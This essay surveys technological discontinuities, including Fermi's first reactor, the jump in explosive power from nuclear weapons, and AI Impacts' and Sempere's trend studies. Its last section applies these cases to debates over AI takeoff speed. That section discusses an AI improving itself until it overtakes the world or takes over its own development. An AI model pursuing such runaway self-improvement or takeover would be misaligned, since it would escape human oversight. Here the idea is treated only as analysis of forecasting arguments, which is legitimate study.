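The next step, detecting the neutrons released by fission, was a clear multiple discovery. Heavy nuclei contain a larger share of neutrons than medium-sized ones, so physicists expected some neutrons to come loose when uranium split. *Neutron production and absorption in uranium* (Anderson, Fermi and Szilard, 1939) cites separate experiments by three teams looking for these neutrons: Hans von Halban, Frédéric Joliot and Lew Kowarski in Paris; Szilard and Walter Zinn in New York; and Anderson, Fermi and H.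 B. Hanstein, also in New York. In Kyoto, Hagiwara took up the same question in *Liberation of Neutrons in the Nuclear Explosion of Uranium* (1939). Szilard had tried to keep the New York results secret, but Joliot declined to cooperate and published. By that spring physicists generally knew that one neutron could produce two or three more, and several saw that a chain reaction might be possible, though Fermi was at first more doubtful than Szilard.

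### How k works

The multiplication factor, k, determines whether a chain reaction can continue. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report), the official American account published in 1945, gives the example of 100 free neutrons moving through a mass of uranium and other material. Some escape, nuclei absorb others without splitting, and the rest cause fissions. If those fissions release 105 new neutrons, k is 1.05 and the reaction grows, but if they release 99, k is 0.99 and it dies out.

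Even below 1, fission multiplies the neutrons from any steady source. Uranium provides a weak source itself, because a few of its nuclei split spontaneously. Each neutron from the source leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, k² in the one after that, and so on, for a total of

$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-k}$$

| k | Neutrons for each one from the source |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
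| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

Raising k from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the number of neutrons by five, while the far smaller rise from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies it by ten. At k = 1 the sum has no limit. Because of this threshold, the reading on a neutron counter climbs faster and faster as k rises smoothly toward 1.

When k is above 1, the reaction no longer needs a neutron source and grows exponentially. After n generations, the number of neutrons has multiplied by kⁿ. It doubles about every 14 generations at k = 1.05, and about every 1,155 at k = 1.0006.

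### A year of test piles

Getting k above 1 with natural uranium was difficult. Slow neutrons readily split uranium-235, but that isotope makes up only 0.7% of the metal. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which absorbs neutrons, especially at certain intermediate speeds. Fermi and Szilard, who were both in New York by 1939, planned to slow neutrons in graphite. They put the uranium in separate lumps so that most neutrons would slow past those speeds while still in the graphite. Impurities in either material would also absorb neutrons.

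Fermi found a way to measure k without building a full-sized reactor. His team stacked a smaller block, or pile, of graphite and uranium, put a neutron source near the bottom, and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out with height. From this they could calculate k for an infinitely large pile, from which no neutrons could escape. The first such pile, in the summer of 1941, was a cube about 8 feet on a side containing about 7 tons of uranium oxide.

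| Date | Uranium in the test pile | k for an infinite pile |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 1941 | Commercial oxide, 2–5% impurities | 0.87 |
| May 1942 | Better oxide, under 1% impurities | 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Newly purified oxide | 1.007 |
| August 1942 | Very pure oxide | 1.04 |
| Late 1942 | Uranium metal | 1.07 |

The August figure comes from Esposito and Pisanti, who treat it as the first above 1. The other figures come from Smyth. At the end of 1941 everyone agreed that purer materials and better arrangements would raise k, but nobody could be certain it would pass 1. On July 1, 1942, before any test had passed 1, Arthur Compton, who headed the project in Chicago, predicted that k would be between 1.04 and 1.05 for highly purified materials with the air removed.

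Most of the gain in k came from industrial chemistry. At the end of 1941, only a few grams of good uranium metal existed. By November 1942 the Chicago group had about six tons, and one supplier's price had fallen from about $1,000 a pound to $22. Graphite makers had cut their product's neutron absorption by about 20%. In an account reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, Fermi counted thirty earlier piles that were too small to sustain a reaction. The reactor therefore built on many small improvements, as the Cornish engines had, but these took less than two years instead of several decades.

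### Predicting the critical layer

In mid-November 1942 the group began building Chicago Pile-1 in a court under the stands of a university sports field. They laid it in layers about four inches thick. Strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons strongly, kept the reaction from starting by accident. Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the center, then measured the radioactivity it had picked up to work out how many neutrons were there.

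The raw readings rose too steeply to be much use for prediction, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the reading. If k for an infinite pile had been exactly 1, this ratio would have stayed constant as the pile grew. Because k was greater than 1, the ratio fell, and it would reach zero when the pile became critical, or able to sustain a chain reaction. The readings below come from *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952), the declassified version of his wartime report.

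| Layers built | Reading (counts per minute) | Squared radius ÷ reading |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |
| 57 | no limit | – |

The reading almost tripled between layers 51 and 54, but the ratio was falling by about five a layer. A straight line through those two points reaches zero just before layer 56, where Fermi placed the critical point. Lines through earlier points are less accurate. One through layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at layer 49, and one through layers 45 and 51 reaches zero at layer 54. When the pile was half built, the group could see that a threshold was coming, but they could place it exactly only in the last few days.

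Their estimates before construction were less accurate. According to Smyth, the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the test piles had given a value of k only 0.003 or 0.004 too low. The designers had also deliberately left a margin in the plan, and they had planned a sphere but built something shaped more like a doorknob.

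### Why the pile was easy to control

On December 2, 1942, Fermi's team withdrew the last cadmium strip in stages until the neutron count rose without leveling off. Atomic Archive's *The Curve is Exponential* describes Fermi closing his slide rule and announcing that the reaction was self-sustaining. The pile ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt, too little to light an ordinary bulb.

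The finished pile had a k of about 1.0006 with all the cadmium removed, so its power would double in about 1,155 neutron generations. A typical neutron in a graphite pile lasts roughly a thousandth of a second before it causes another fission or disappears. If all neutrons behaved that way, the power would double in little more than a second, but Fermi measured a doubling time of about a minute.

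The difference comes from the roughly 0.7% of neutrons in uranium fission that the fragments release after a delay. The delay averages about 13 seconds and can last a minute or more. Averaged over all the neutrons, it adds about 0.007 × 13, or 0.09 seconds, to the generation time. By this rough calculation the power should double in a little under two minutes, close enough to Fermi's figure to show that the delayed neutrons determined how fast the power rose.

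Without the delayed neutrons, the pile would not have been critical at all:

$$1.0006 \times (1 - 0.007) \approx 0.994$$

Prompt neutrons alone could not sustain the reaction in the Chicago pile, so it could grow only as delayed neutrons appeared. Above a second threshold, at a k of about 1.007, prompt neutrons can sustain the reaction by themselves and the power can double in a fraction of a second. The pile stayed well below that threshold. Smyth compares the effect of the delay to inertia. Physicists had known about delayed neutrons before they built the pile, and they measured them again because control depended on them.

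An operator could hold the power steady by occasionally moving a strip an inch or less. When one of the strips was a centimeter from its critical position, the power took hours to change much. On December 12 the team raised the power to about 200 watts, 400 times the level of the first run, which took fewer than nine doublings. They stopped because the pile had no shielding and they did not want to expose people outside the building to too much radiation.

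The first run therefore confirmed what the physicists expected. Engineers had assumed the pile would work and were already planning much larger reactors to make plutonium, another material for bombs. It had taken more than a year to raise k from 0.87, although writers on AI have since used the pile's sudden start as an analogy.

### From TNT to the atomic bomb

Physicists also predicted the bomb's power before they had a chain reaction. In November 1941 a National Academy of Sciences committee (1941) reported that explosive fission might become the dominant factor in military action within a few years. According to Smyth, calculations from about that time suggested that a kilogram of uranium-235 might release a tenth of its energy in an explosion, equivalent to 2,000 tons of TNT. Physicists in Germany, France, Britain, Japan and the Soviet Union had also seen that a fission bomb might be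 possible.

The bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 were equivalent to 15,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated explosive power of nuclear weapons deliverable in first strike* (2026). The Nagasaki bomb weighed about 4.7 metric tons, so for its weight it was

$$\frac{21{,}000}{4.7} \approx 4{,}500$$

times as powerful as TNT. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that earlier explosives had gone from about 0.5 to about 2 on this scale in roughly a thousand years.

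That is two doublings, or one every 500 years. Going from 2 to 4,500 is just over 11 doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the unrounded data and gets about 7,000 years. Without early gunpowder, whose power is the least certain, the jump is still more than 3,000 years. The comparison is between the whole bomb, casing included, and bare chemical explosives, so it slightly understates the advance. No reasonable line through the earlier points comes close to the new one, so this is a robust discontinuity, unlike Watt's engine.

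The pace of improvement also changed. By 1960, the best weapons were 5 million times as powerful as TNT for their weight, according to *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015). That is another ten doublings in 15 years, almost as many as in the original jump.

### What a ton of explosive power cost

The result is quite different if one measures explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts collected the following rough figures, in 2014 dollars.

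| Explosive | Cost for the power of a ton of TNT |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, including the whole project | $111,000 |
| American weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

On these figures, the first atomic bombs were no cheaper than TNT for the same energy, and about ten times as expensive if development costs are included. The evidence is weak. The cost of one more bomb comes from an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot of the Nagasaki mission what the bomb had cost, and the pilot answered about $25 million. The prices for TNT and ammonium nitrate cover only the explosive, not the casing or fuse, so finished conventional bombs cost more than the table shows.

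Energy per dollar is also an imperfect measure of military value. One bomber could deliver an atomic bomb, whereas thousands of ordinary bombs need a fleet of aircraft and crews. On the other hand, a single large explosion does less damage than the same energy spread over many small ones. AI Impacts concludes only that nuclear weapons were probably not surprisingly cheap in 1945, which seems right. It could not calculate a discontinuity in cost because it had no series of earlier prices for comparison.

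### Explaining the jump

The new energy source explains most of the jump. A molecule of TNT weighs about as much as an atom of uranium-235, but it releases about 10 electron volts when it explodes, while the uranium atom releases about 200 million when it splits. Per pound of material that reacts, fission therefore yields about 20 million times as much energy. Grace points out that there was no energy source in between. Chemists could rearrange atoms to make slightly better explosives, but this work would not have led gradually to a bomb fifty or five hundred times as strong as TNT.

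Grace also finds that the need for a critical mass, which rules out very small nuclear explosions, explains very little of the jump. Physicists learned of fission less than seven years before the first test, so even if nuclear weapons had improved gradually over that time, they would have gained about a thousand years' worth of earlier progress each year. If the Nagasaki bomb had released only a hundredth of its energy, it would still have been 45 times as powerful as TNT for its weight, which is about 2,200 years of progress at the old rate of one doubling every 500 years.

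The threshold better explains why nobody built a weak first version. Smyth notes that the bomb's designers could not make a small atomic explosion as an experiment, so theory was unusually important. The Wrights could glide for two minutes, find a fault and fix it. Physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, had to calculate much of what would happen before they could test a complete bomb. They could do so because they had good theory and years of neutron measurements, most of which did not require an explosion.

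The money spent on the bomb explains when it arrived better than it explains the size of the jump. Atomic Archive's *The First Pile* puts the cost of the Manhattan Project, the American program to build the bomb, at $2 billion, which Grace converts to about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. About 90% went on factories and on producing the uranium and plutonium. The project employed more than 100,000 people, and when its leaders could not tell which of several methods would work, they often paid for all of them at once to save time. If a smaller budget had delayed the bomb by twenty years, the jump of seven thousand years would have been only about twenty years smaller. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, but its scientists had detailed information from spies, so that date is a poor guide to how soon an independent project would have succeeded.

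Such heavy spending also made sense because fission was discovered so late. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that the United States tried to build the bomb almost as soon as people realized it was feasible. By then the country could already afford the factories. If chemists had discovered fission in 1900, the cost of a bomb might have fallen for decades before any government was willing to pay for one. The first bomb would still have been thousands of times as powerful as the same weight of TNT, but it would have surprised far fewer people.

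## A search for jumps in 38 technological trends

Nuclear weapons were a clear jump in explosive power and Watt's engine was a doubtful one in efficiency, but a few famous inventions can't show how common such jumps are. From 2015 to 2020, AI Impacts looked for jumps in 38 trends, from building heights to syphilis deaths. It found ten events that clearly put some measure of technology at least a century ahead of its earlier trend.

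### How the researchers chose and measured cases

The group collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly. Some came from acquaintances or questions posted on Facebook and Quora, and the researchers found others by searching Google for pictures of steep graphs. They also offered rewards for strong examples, ranging from $50 to $500 according to Discover. About fifty suggestions remained unexamined or unfinished, and many were left out of the study because nobody could find data.

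The available data also influenced what the researchers measured. In an example from AI Impacts, if somebody said that fishing hooks had become much stronger in 1997, the researchers might look for data on the strength of hooks over time, but also on their cost or the number of fish one hook could catch. They recorded the best performance they were confident of at each date, so if a record was somewhere between 10 and 12, they entered 10.

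They then compared each new reading with the trend up to that point, revising the trend as more data came in, and listed every jump of at least ten years, marking those of a hundred or more as large. Katja Grace then decided which jumps were robust, and most were not, including the following two. In 1569, Beauvais Cathedral in France surpassed the tallest freestanding structure of the time by about two meters. That counts as more than a century of progress, because the record had risen by little more than a centimeter a year since 10,000 BC. Columbus crossed the Atlantic much faster on his second voyage than on his first, which the formula converts into 1,465 years of progress. AI Impacts attributes this to chance, an experienced crew and the fact that this time he intended to go where he landed.

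### Ten events

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number found | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one | 20 (53%) | 15 (39%) | 16 (42%) | 12 (32%) |

The 14 large, robust jumps came from these ten events.

| Event | Measure | Jump in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 |
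| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest altitude of an object | 227 |
| First nonstop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of passengers and of weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
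| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | about 7,000 |
| R-7 missile, 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Ten events produced 14 jumps because some of the trends overlap. The pyramid appears in three trends for the height of structures, and the *Great Eastern* and the 1919 flight appear in two trends each. But double counting doesn't explain the high share of trends with a jump. Nine of the 21 subject areas in the study had at least one large, robust jump, or seven of 19 if the three areas about crossing the Atlantic count as one.

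Large, robust jumps accounted for about 14% of the total progress in an average trend, although only 1.4% of new readings produced one. The average trend had about one such jump per thousand years.

AI Impacts treats these rates as loose upper bounds. People had nominated most of these technologies because they seemed to have jumped, so finding a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends doesn't mean that 32% of all trends have one. The bounds are loose because several series cover only part of a technology's history, and the researchers may have missed jumps outside those periods. Grace also came to think that jumps were more common than she had first believed, partly because the group kept finding them where it hadn't been looking.

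### The Atlantic telegraph

Until 1858 every message between Europe and North America went by ship. At the record steamship speed of 14 knots, the crossing took about nine days. The first telegraph cable was barely usable and failed within weeks. A message from Queen Victoria took 16½ hours to transmit over it, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

That message had 98 words, so the cable carried about six words an hour. The study used a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, which the cable could have delivered in roughly four hours. For anything over about 1,400 words, a ship would have been faster. The jump of 2,085 years therefore applies only to short messages. The second cable, in 1866, was so much faster that it produced another jump, even with the first cable included in the earlier trend.

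The telegraph developed on land, separately from ships, which had always been the fastest way to send messages overseas. AI Impacts expected jumps to be more likely in a measure as narrow as overseas message speed, because it excludes technologies that worked only over land, such as chains of semaphore towers, which might have filled some of the gap in speed between ships and the telegraph.

Cyrus Field, an American businessman, led all five attempts to lay a cable between 1857 and 1866 and kept raising money after others lost interest. Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. But his persistence would have affected the date much more than the size of the jump, since any working cable would have been far faster than a ship.

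### Crossing the ocean by airplane and missile

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. They averaged 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest ocean liner. Liners had been getting faster in small steps for eighty years, as shipping companies competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest regular crossing.

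Airplanes had been getting faster in small steps too. Airspeed records from 1903 to 1976 contain only one jump of more than ten years, a 19-year jump by the Fairey Delta 2, a British experimental jet, in 1956. But airplanes couldn't affect the Atlantic record until they could fly the 1,600 miles or so needed to cross the ocean. Once they could, more than a decade of gains in speed entered the record at once.

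Grace checks this explanation by imagining that the Wright Flyer could have crossed the Atlantic in 1903. Its top speed was about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the best liner averaged in 1909, so it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a discontinuity. The jump required longer range, but it was large because airplanes had become so much faster before they could cross.

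The intercontinental missile also had to cross a threshold of range, but in its case physics linked range directly to speed. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it has to start fast enough to coast to its target. Suppose it leaves at 45 degrees, with equal horizontal and vertical speeds u. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the earth, it stays up for 2u/g seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and travels

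$$R = u \times \frac{2u}{g}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{gR}{2}}$$

For a range of 2,600 kilometers, about the shortest Atlantic crossing, u is roughly 3,600 meters per second, or 7,000 knots. Before the missile, the record for carrying a weapon across the ocean was 288 knots, set by a propeller airplane in 1945.

The Soviet Union's R-7 made its first successful test flight in August 1957. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts its speed at around 10,000 knots, with considerable uncertainty, but any speed of at least 2,314 knots would have put the missile a century or more ahead of the trend. By the same formula, a missile slower than that would have come down within 300 kilometers.

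Anyone following rocket speeds could therefore have predicted a jump, as long as rockets kept improving faster than airplanes. The record of Atlantic crossings alone showed no sign of it, because rockets did not appear there until they could cross the ocean.

### The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun

Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed the *Great Eastern* to carry 4,000 passengers from England to Australia without refueling. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size*, the ship had about six times the volume of any other afloat. Its iron construction helped make that possible, since the largest wooden ships were already straining under their own length. But too few people wanted to make the voyage, so the owners tried the Atlantic instead. Their American venture brought in $120,000, against an expected $700,000. They eventually sold the ship, and it laid the second telegraph cable.

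Nobody built a ship longer than Brunel's Great Eastern until 1899. This suggests that Brunel made it much larger than shipowners needed, and that the jump in size reflects a bad business decision as well as better engineering.

A hyperbolic trend makes the jump much smaller, at 11 years, because the curve that best fits the tonnage of the British navy's largest ships rises to infinity in about 1869. On that curve, even a ship of unlimited size launched in 1858 could have been only 11 years early, so the smaller jump doesn't show that the ship was ordinary. Real ships soon departed from the curve, which is a good reason not to rely on it.

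The German army used the Paris Gun to shell Paris from 75 miles away in 1918. Its shells rose 42,300 meters, about 25 miles. Grace gives the previous record as around one mile, but this must be a mistake, because the group's table lists a balloon at 7,280 meters in 1803. The calculated jump of 227 years starts from a 1914 record of about 17,000 meters.

The gun was a poor weapon because it fired a small shell, was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city, and needed new barrels often. It was meant to frighten Parisians, and its shells went high only because they had to go far. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anybody thought it worth building. If so, the altitude record jumped because what people wanted had changed.

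Since 1800, the altitude reached by objects has had five jumps of more than ten years of progress. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in manned altitude* (2022) finds only one such jump for people, of 23 years, when Yuri Gagarin went into space in 1961.

Across the whole study, jumps were most common in what AI Impacts calls product features, qualities such as a ship's size that are useful but not the main purpose of the product. The 16 trends of this kind averaged 4.6 jumps each, counting the doubtful ones, and the other 22 averaged 0.7. One possible explanation, which Grace raises as an open question, is that progress is smoother when many people compete directly to improve a measure, as the liner companies did for the Blue Riband. Features are also easier to measure than overall value, so researchers had a better chance of finding jumps in them. Only three trends came close to measuring overall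 value, and their data were particularly poor.

### Superconductors and changes of pace

A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. In 1911 mercury became the first known superconductor, with a limit of 4.2 kelvin, or about −269°C. Over the next 75 years physicists raised the record temperature to just over 23 kelvin. The theory they accepted from 1957 seemed to rule out superconductivity much above 30 kelvin.

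In 1986 two researchers who had turned from metal alloys to ceramics found a copper-based compound that worked at about 35 kelvin. This was the theoretical surprise, and it won a Nobel Prize, but it was only a modest advance in temperature. The large jump came the next year, when a related compound, YBa₂Cu₃O₇, reached 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* gives the earlier rate as 0.41 kelvin a year, so the jump was

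$$\frac{93 - 35}{0.41} - 1 \approx 140 \text{ years}$$

The record then rose by an average of 5.7 kelvin a year, about 14 times the old rate. The discovery had opened a family of materials to search.

Discontinuities also seem to have coincided with changes in the rate of progress in other trends. Grace counted 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply at least once. In 14 of them, at least one of these changes coincided with a discontinuity. If the pattern is real, people who see a jump should expect further fast progress.

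The method must account for part of this pattern. If a measure that has been rising by 1 a year starts rising by 20 a year, a reading one year later will be 19 years ahead of the old trend. It will count as a discontinuity even though the measure never jumped. Because AI Impacts accepts a faster trend only after two surprises in a row, most sharp accelerations will produce at least one apparent jump. For superconductors, a year at the new rate would have added only about 13 years of extra progress, so most of the 140-year jump was real.

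Fast progress also did not always last. The Pyramid of Djoser, at 62.5 meters, was nearly five times as tall as anything before it. Within about a century the Egyptians had built a pyramid 146.5 meters tall, and nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

### Famous inventions with no clear jump

Syphilis was one of the main uses of penicillin, but AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* finds no jump of more than ten years in American deaths from the disease between 1916 and 2015. Deaths fell fastest slightly before penicillin could have been in wide use. Reported cases show no jump either, but that series provides little evidence of the earlier trend because it starts in 1941, the year doctors first treated a patient with penicillin.

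Before penicillin, doctors already had an effective treatment for syphilis, nicknamed the "magic bullet". Penicillin may not have been much better at curing patients who completed the treatment, but it was far less unpleasant. Doctors had used mercury before the magic bullet, and some later deliberately infected patients with malaria. The total burden of treatment, including both expense and suffering, was therefore already falling quickly. AI Impacts doubts that penicillin caused a large, sudden drop in that burden, but had no figures to test this.

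The estimate that Whitney's cotton gin produced a jump of 10 to 25 years in cotton cleaned per worker is not robust. Two obscure gins from 1747 and 1788 each look like a jump of more than a thousand years, but missing records of earlier machines could easily explain that. Either way, gins seem to have been improving quickly before Whitney. American cotton production was growing about as fast before his gin as after it, and people kept using other methods for at least sixty years.

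Telegraph cables caused two of the largest jumps in the study, both in one narrow measure of communication, but a broader measure of telecommunications capacity rose steadily. This common measure multiplies the amount of information a system can carry per second by the distance it can carry it. Across all technologies combined, including the telegraph, it had no jump of more than ten years from 1840 to 2015. The total capacity of cables under the Atlantic also grew smoothly from 1956 to 2018.

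The printing press is harder to judge because the figures for book production are 50 or 100 years apart. Book production jumped after the press was invented, but it had also made jumps of similar size in earlier centuries. The growth rate changed more clearly, as the number of books produced began doubling every 43 years instead of every 104. Book prices fell sharply, but they seem to have fallen about as much not long before, when paper replaced parchment.

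### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

In 2020 Nuño Sempere, who had suggested cases to AI Impacts, tried to avoid choosing technologies because they had jumps. For *A prior for technological discontinuities*, he took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, read mainly the Wikipedia article on each, and judged for himself whether it had a discontinuity. He decided that 19 did, 13 might have and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

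Sempere guessed that about a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' tests for size and robustness. That would be 4 in 50, or 8%, against AI Impacts' 32%. The gap is consistent with AI Impacts' figure being an upper bound, but the 8% depends on a guess. Sempere also thought the robustness requirement was too strict, since it excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

Sempere's yearly rate, however, can look ten times higher than AI Impacts' rate. The technologies with a big discontinuity took an average of 1,055 years to reach their first one, which suggests a chance of about 0.1% a year. When Sempere left out printing and counted from 1750, or later if the technology was newer, the average wait fell to 88 years and the rate rose to about 1% a year. Both rates leave out every technology that never had a big jump. After allowing for those, he again gets about 0.1% a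 year, the same as AI Impacts' rate for its selected trends. This agreement is weaker than it looks because the two studies counted different things.

Sempere's looser approach let him include technologies without good data, but makes his results hard to check. The aviation entry in *Added techprior database* (Sempere, 2020) records a big discontinuity because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which is a judgment about the inventors. The Wrights' control system may well have been a leap, but airspeed records rose without a jump of more than ten years' progress until 1956.

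An AI Impacts researcher replied that eight of Sempere's technologies overlapped with the group's own cases. Sempere thought seven of the eight plausibly had a big discontinuity, while the group had found discontinuities in three. The researcher added that a broad category such as robotics might contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are rare in any particular measure. Sempere checked this by dividing his list into broad and narrow technologies, and 24% of each had a big discontinuity. Medium-sized discontinuities were more common among the broad technologies (29%) than the narrow ones (10%). The list has only 50 technologies, so neither comparison is conclusive.

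Another commenter objected to the whole exercise, arguing that with enough hindsight and enough variables, a researcher can make almost any development look continuous, but that this continuity may mean little to the people affected. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. Sempere answered that he had not been looking for excuses to call things continuous. He had counted radar as a discontinuity, even though it went through several versions during the Second World War, because it improved so fast and made German submarines much less effective.

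The objection is a good reason not to treat a smooth graph as proof that people had time to adapt, since ships could improve steadily for centuries in Europe and still arrive without warning in Mexico. But AI Impacts was studying a different question, which was whether the technologies themselves improved in jumps.

### Poor data and a changing yardstick

Missing records can create jumps or hide them. For Atlantic crossings between Columbus and 1841, AI Impacts had a database of more than 36,000 slave-ship voyages, but only three of them set records. These were so much faster than the rest that AI Impacts suspected errors or unusual ships, and it did not look for jumps in that period. Grace expects more careful work to change many details but to add or remove no more than three of the ten main events.

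The choice of trend line is a more general weakness. A researcher who judges by eye whether a jump is robust has no fixed standard for how far performance normally strays from its trend. Data on more than thirty technologies suggest that performance tends to grow by a steady percentage a year, with random shocks whose effects last. If so, a measurement taken after a long gap can be far from the old line without any breakthrough. Newer measures of breakthroughs in patents and papers, such as the disruption index, don't solve this problem because they track how later inventors and authors cited a piece of work, not how much better a machine became.

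Measuring jumps in years also makes them harder to find in fast-moving fields. Before 1943, the intensity of the brightest artificial light grew by about half a percent a year, so a century of progress meant an improvement of about 65%. Over the next 65 years, mostly because of lasers, it grew by an average of 90% a year. At that rate, a large discontinuity would require a light about 10²⁸ times as intense as the previous brightest. This may partly explain why Grace found that seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

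## What the Wright Flyer and the first reactor are said to show about AI

A survey gives every technology the same weight, but some writers on AI think a few cases are much more informative than the rest because AI resembles them in some important way. Two cases they favor are the first nuclear reactor and the Wright Flyer. The arguments come mainly from two long exchanges.

In late 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. According to *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a live debate followed in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014. In September 2021 Yudkowsky had a similar argument in an online chat with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Christiano had argued for gradual progress in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, but Astral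 Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### The reactor as a model of self-improvement

Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, compares a self-improving AI to the Chicago reactor. Improvements take the place of neutrons, so k is the average number of further improvements each one leads to. At a k of 0.9994 a burst of improvement dies out, but at 1.0006, the figure for Fermi's reactor, it keeps growing. Fermi's team added material slowly and steadily, and an AI might get better at AI research in the same way until its progress became self-sustaining.

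Yudkowsky used the comparison again in 2021 to dispute Christiano's claim that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He replied that a reactor behaves very differently at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 than at 1.001. He had also argued in 2008 that a gentle, steady pace was the least likely outcome. He reasoned that when a system works on its own ability to improve, the gains either run out or explode, which he calls "foom", unless returns diminish at exactly the right rate.

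The speed of growth also depends on how long each round of improvement takes. A typical neutron in the reactor lasted about a thousandth of a second. Yudkowsky expects an AI's rounds to be short too, and Astral Codex Ten quotes his example of minds a million times faster than ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. A reader of his December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* objected that he underestimated the importance of experiments, since an AI can't discover everything just by thinking. If each round has to wait for a laboratory test or a new chip, it might take weeks.

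The table shows how long the rate of improvement would take to double if k and the length of a round stayed the same.

| k | Rounds to double | If a round takes a week | If a round takes an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.001 | 693 | 13 years | 29 days |
| 1.01 | 70 | 16 months | 3 days |
| 1.03 | 23 | 5 months | 1 day |
| 1.1 | 7 | 7 weeks | 7 hours |

So crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee a noticeable explosion. That also requires k to rise well above 1 or the rounds to be short, and the existence of a threshold doesn't imply either.

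The reactor also showed warning signs before it became critical. Below k = 1, a pile multiplies the neutrons it gets from another source. In AI research, that other source is people. By the same formula, an AI with a k of 0.5 would double the output of human researchers, one at 0.9 would multiply it by ten, and one at 0.99 by a hundred. If AI resembles the reactor, research should speed up enormously before AI can do it without people. Christiano similarly expects AI to double the whole field's productivity first and take over only later. But the model doesn't predict how long the warning period would last. In Chicago, the neutron count nearly tripled over the last few layers, which took only days to build.

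### A month before a day

Christiano's main reply is that takeoff speed should change gradually. If some AI could take off in a day, an earlier one could have done it in a month, and so would have taken off first. His rough guess was that the time required halves every year. Going from a month to a day takes about five halvings, so the slower system would come about five years earlier.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that an AI able to take off in two years would come before one able to take off in two hours. They disagreed about whether it would come more than two years before. If the gap were only six months, the faster system would overtake the slower one and finish first. Christiano guessed the gap would be about 13 years.

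Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who joined the chat, described the disagreement in terms of how long an AI would need to take off. An AI that can't improve itself at all would never take off. At some point the time needed becomes finite, and Yudkowsky expects it to be short from the start, whereas Christiano expects it to be long at first and then shrink.

The reactor's history gives Christiano little support here. If each round takes an hour, shortening the doubling time from a month to a day means raising k from 1.001 to 1.03. Between May and August 1942, better materials raised k in Fermi's test piles from 0.98 to 1.04, and at that pace the change would take about six weeks. But there is no reason AI research should improve at the same rate as the purity of uranium. The argument depends on how quickly k rises near the threshold, and finding that rate for AI would require measurements of AI.

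Christiano's gradual takeoff is hardly slow, either. In the fastest version he found plausible, AI's output doubles once a year until AI takes over its own development, then in six months, then in three, and so on. Those shrinking intervals add up to

$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}$$

Physical limits would stop the series at some point, but the world would already be unrecognizable a year after the handover. The dispute is mostly about what happens before the handover.

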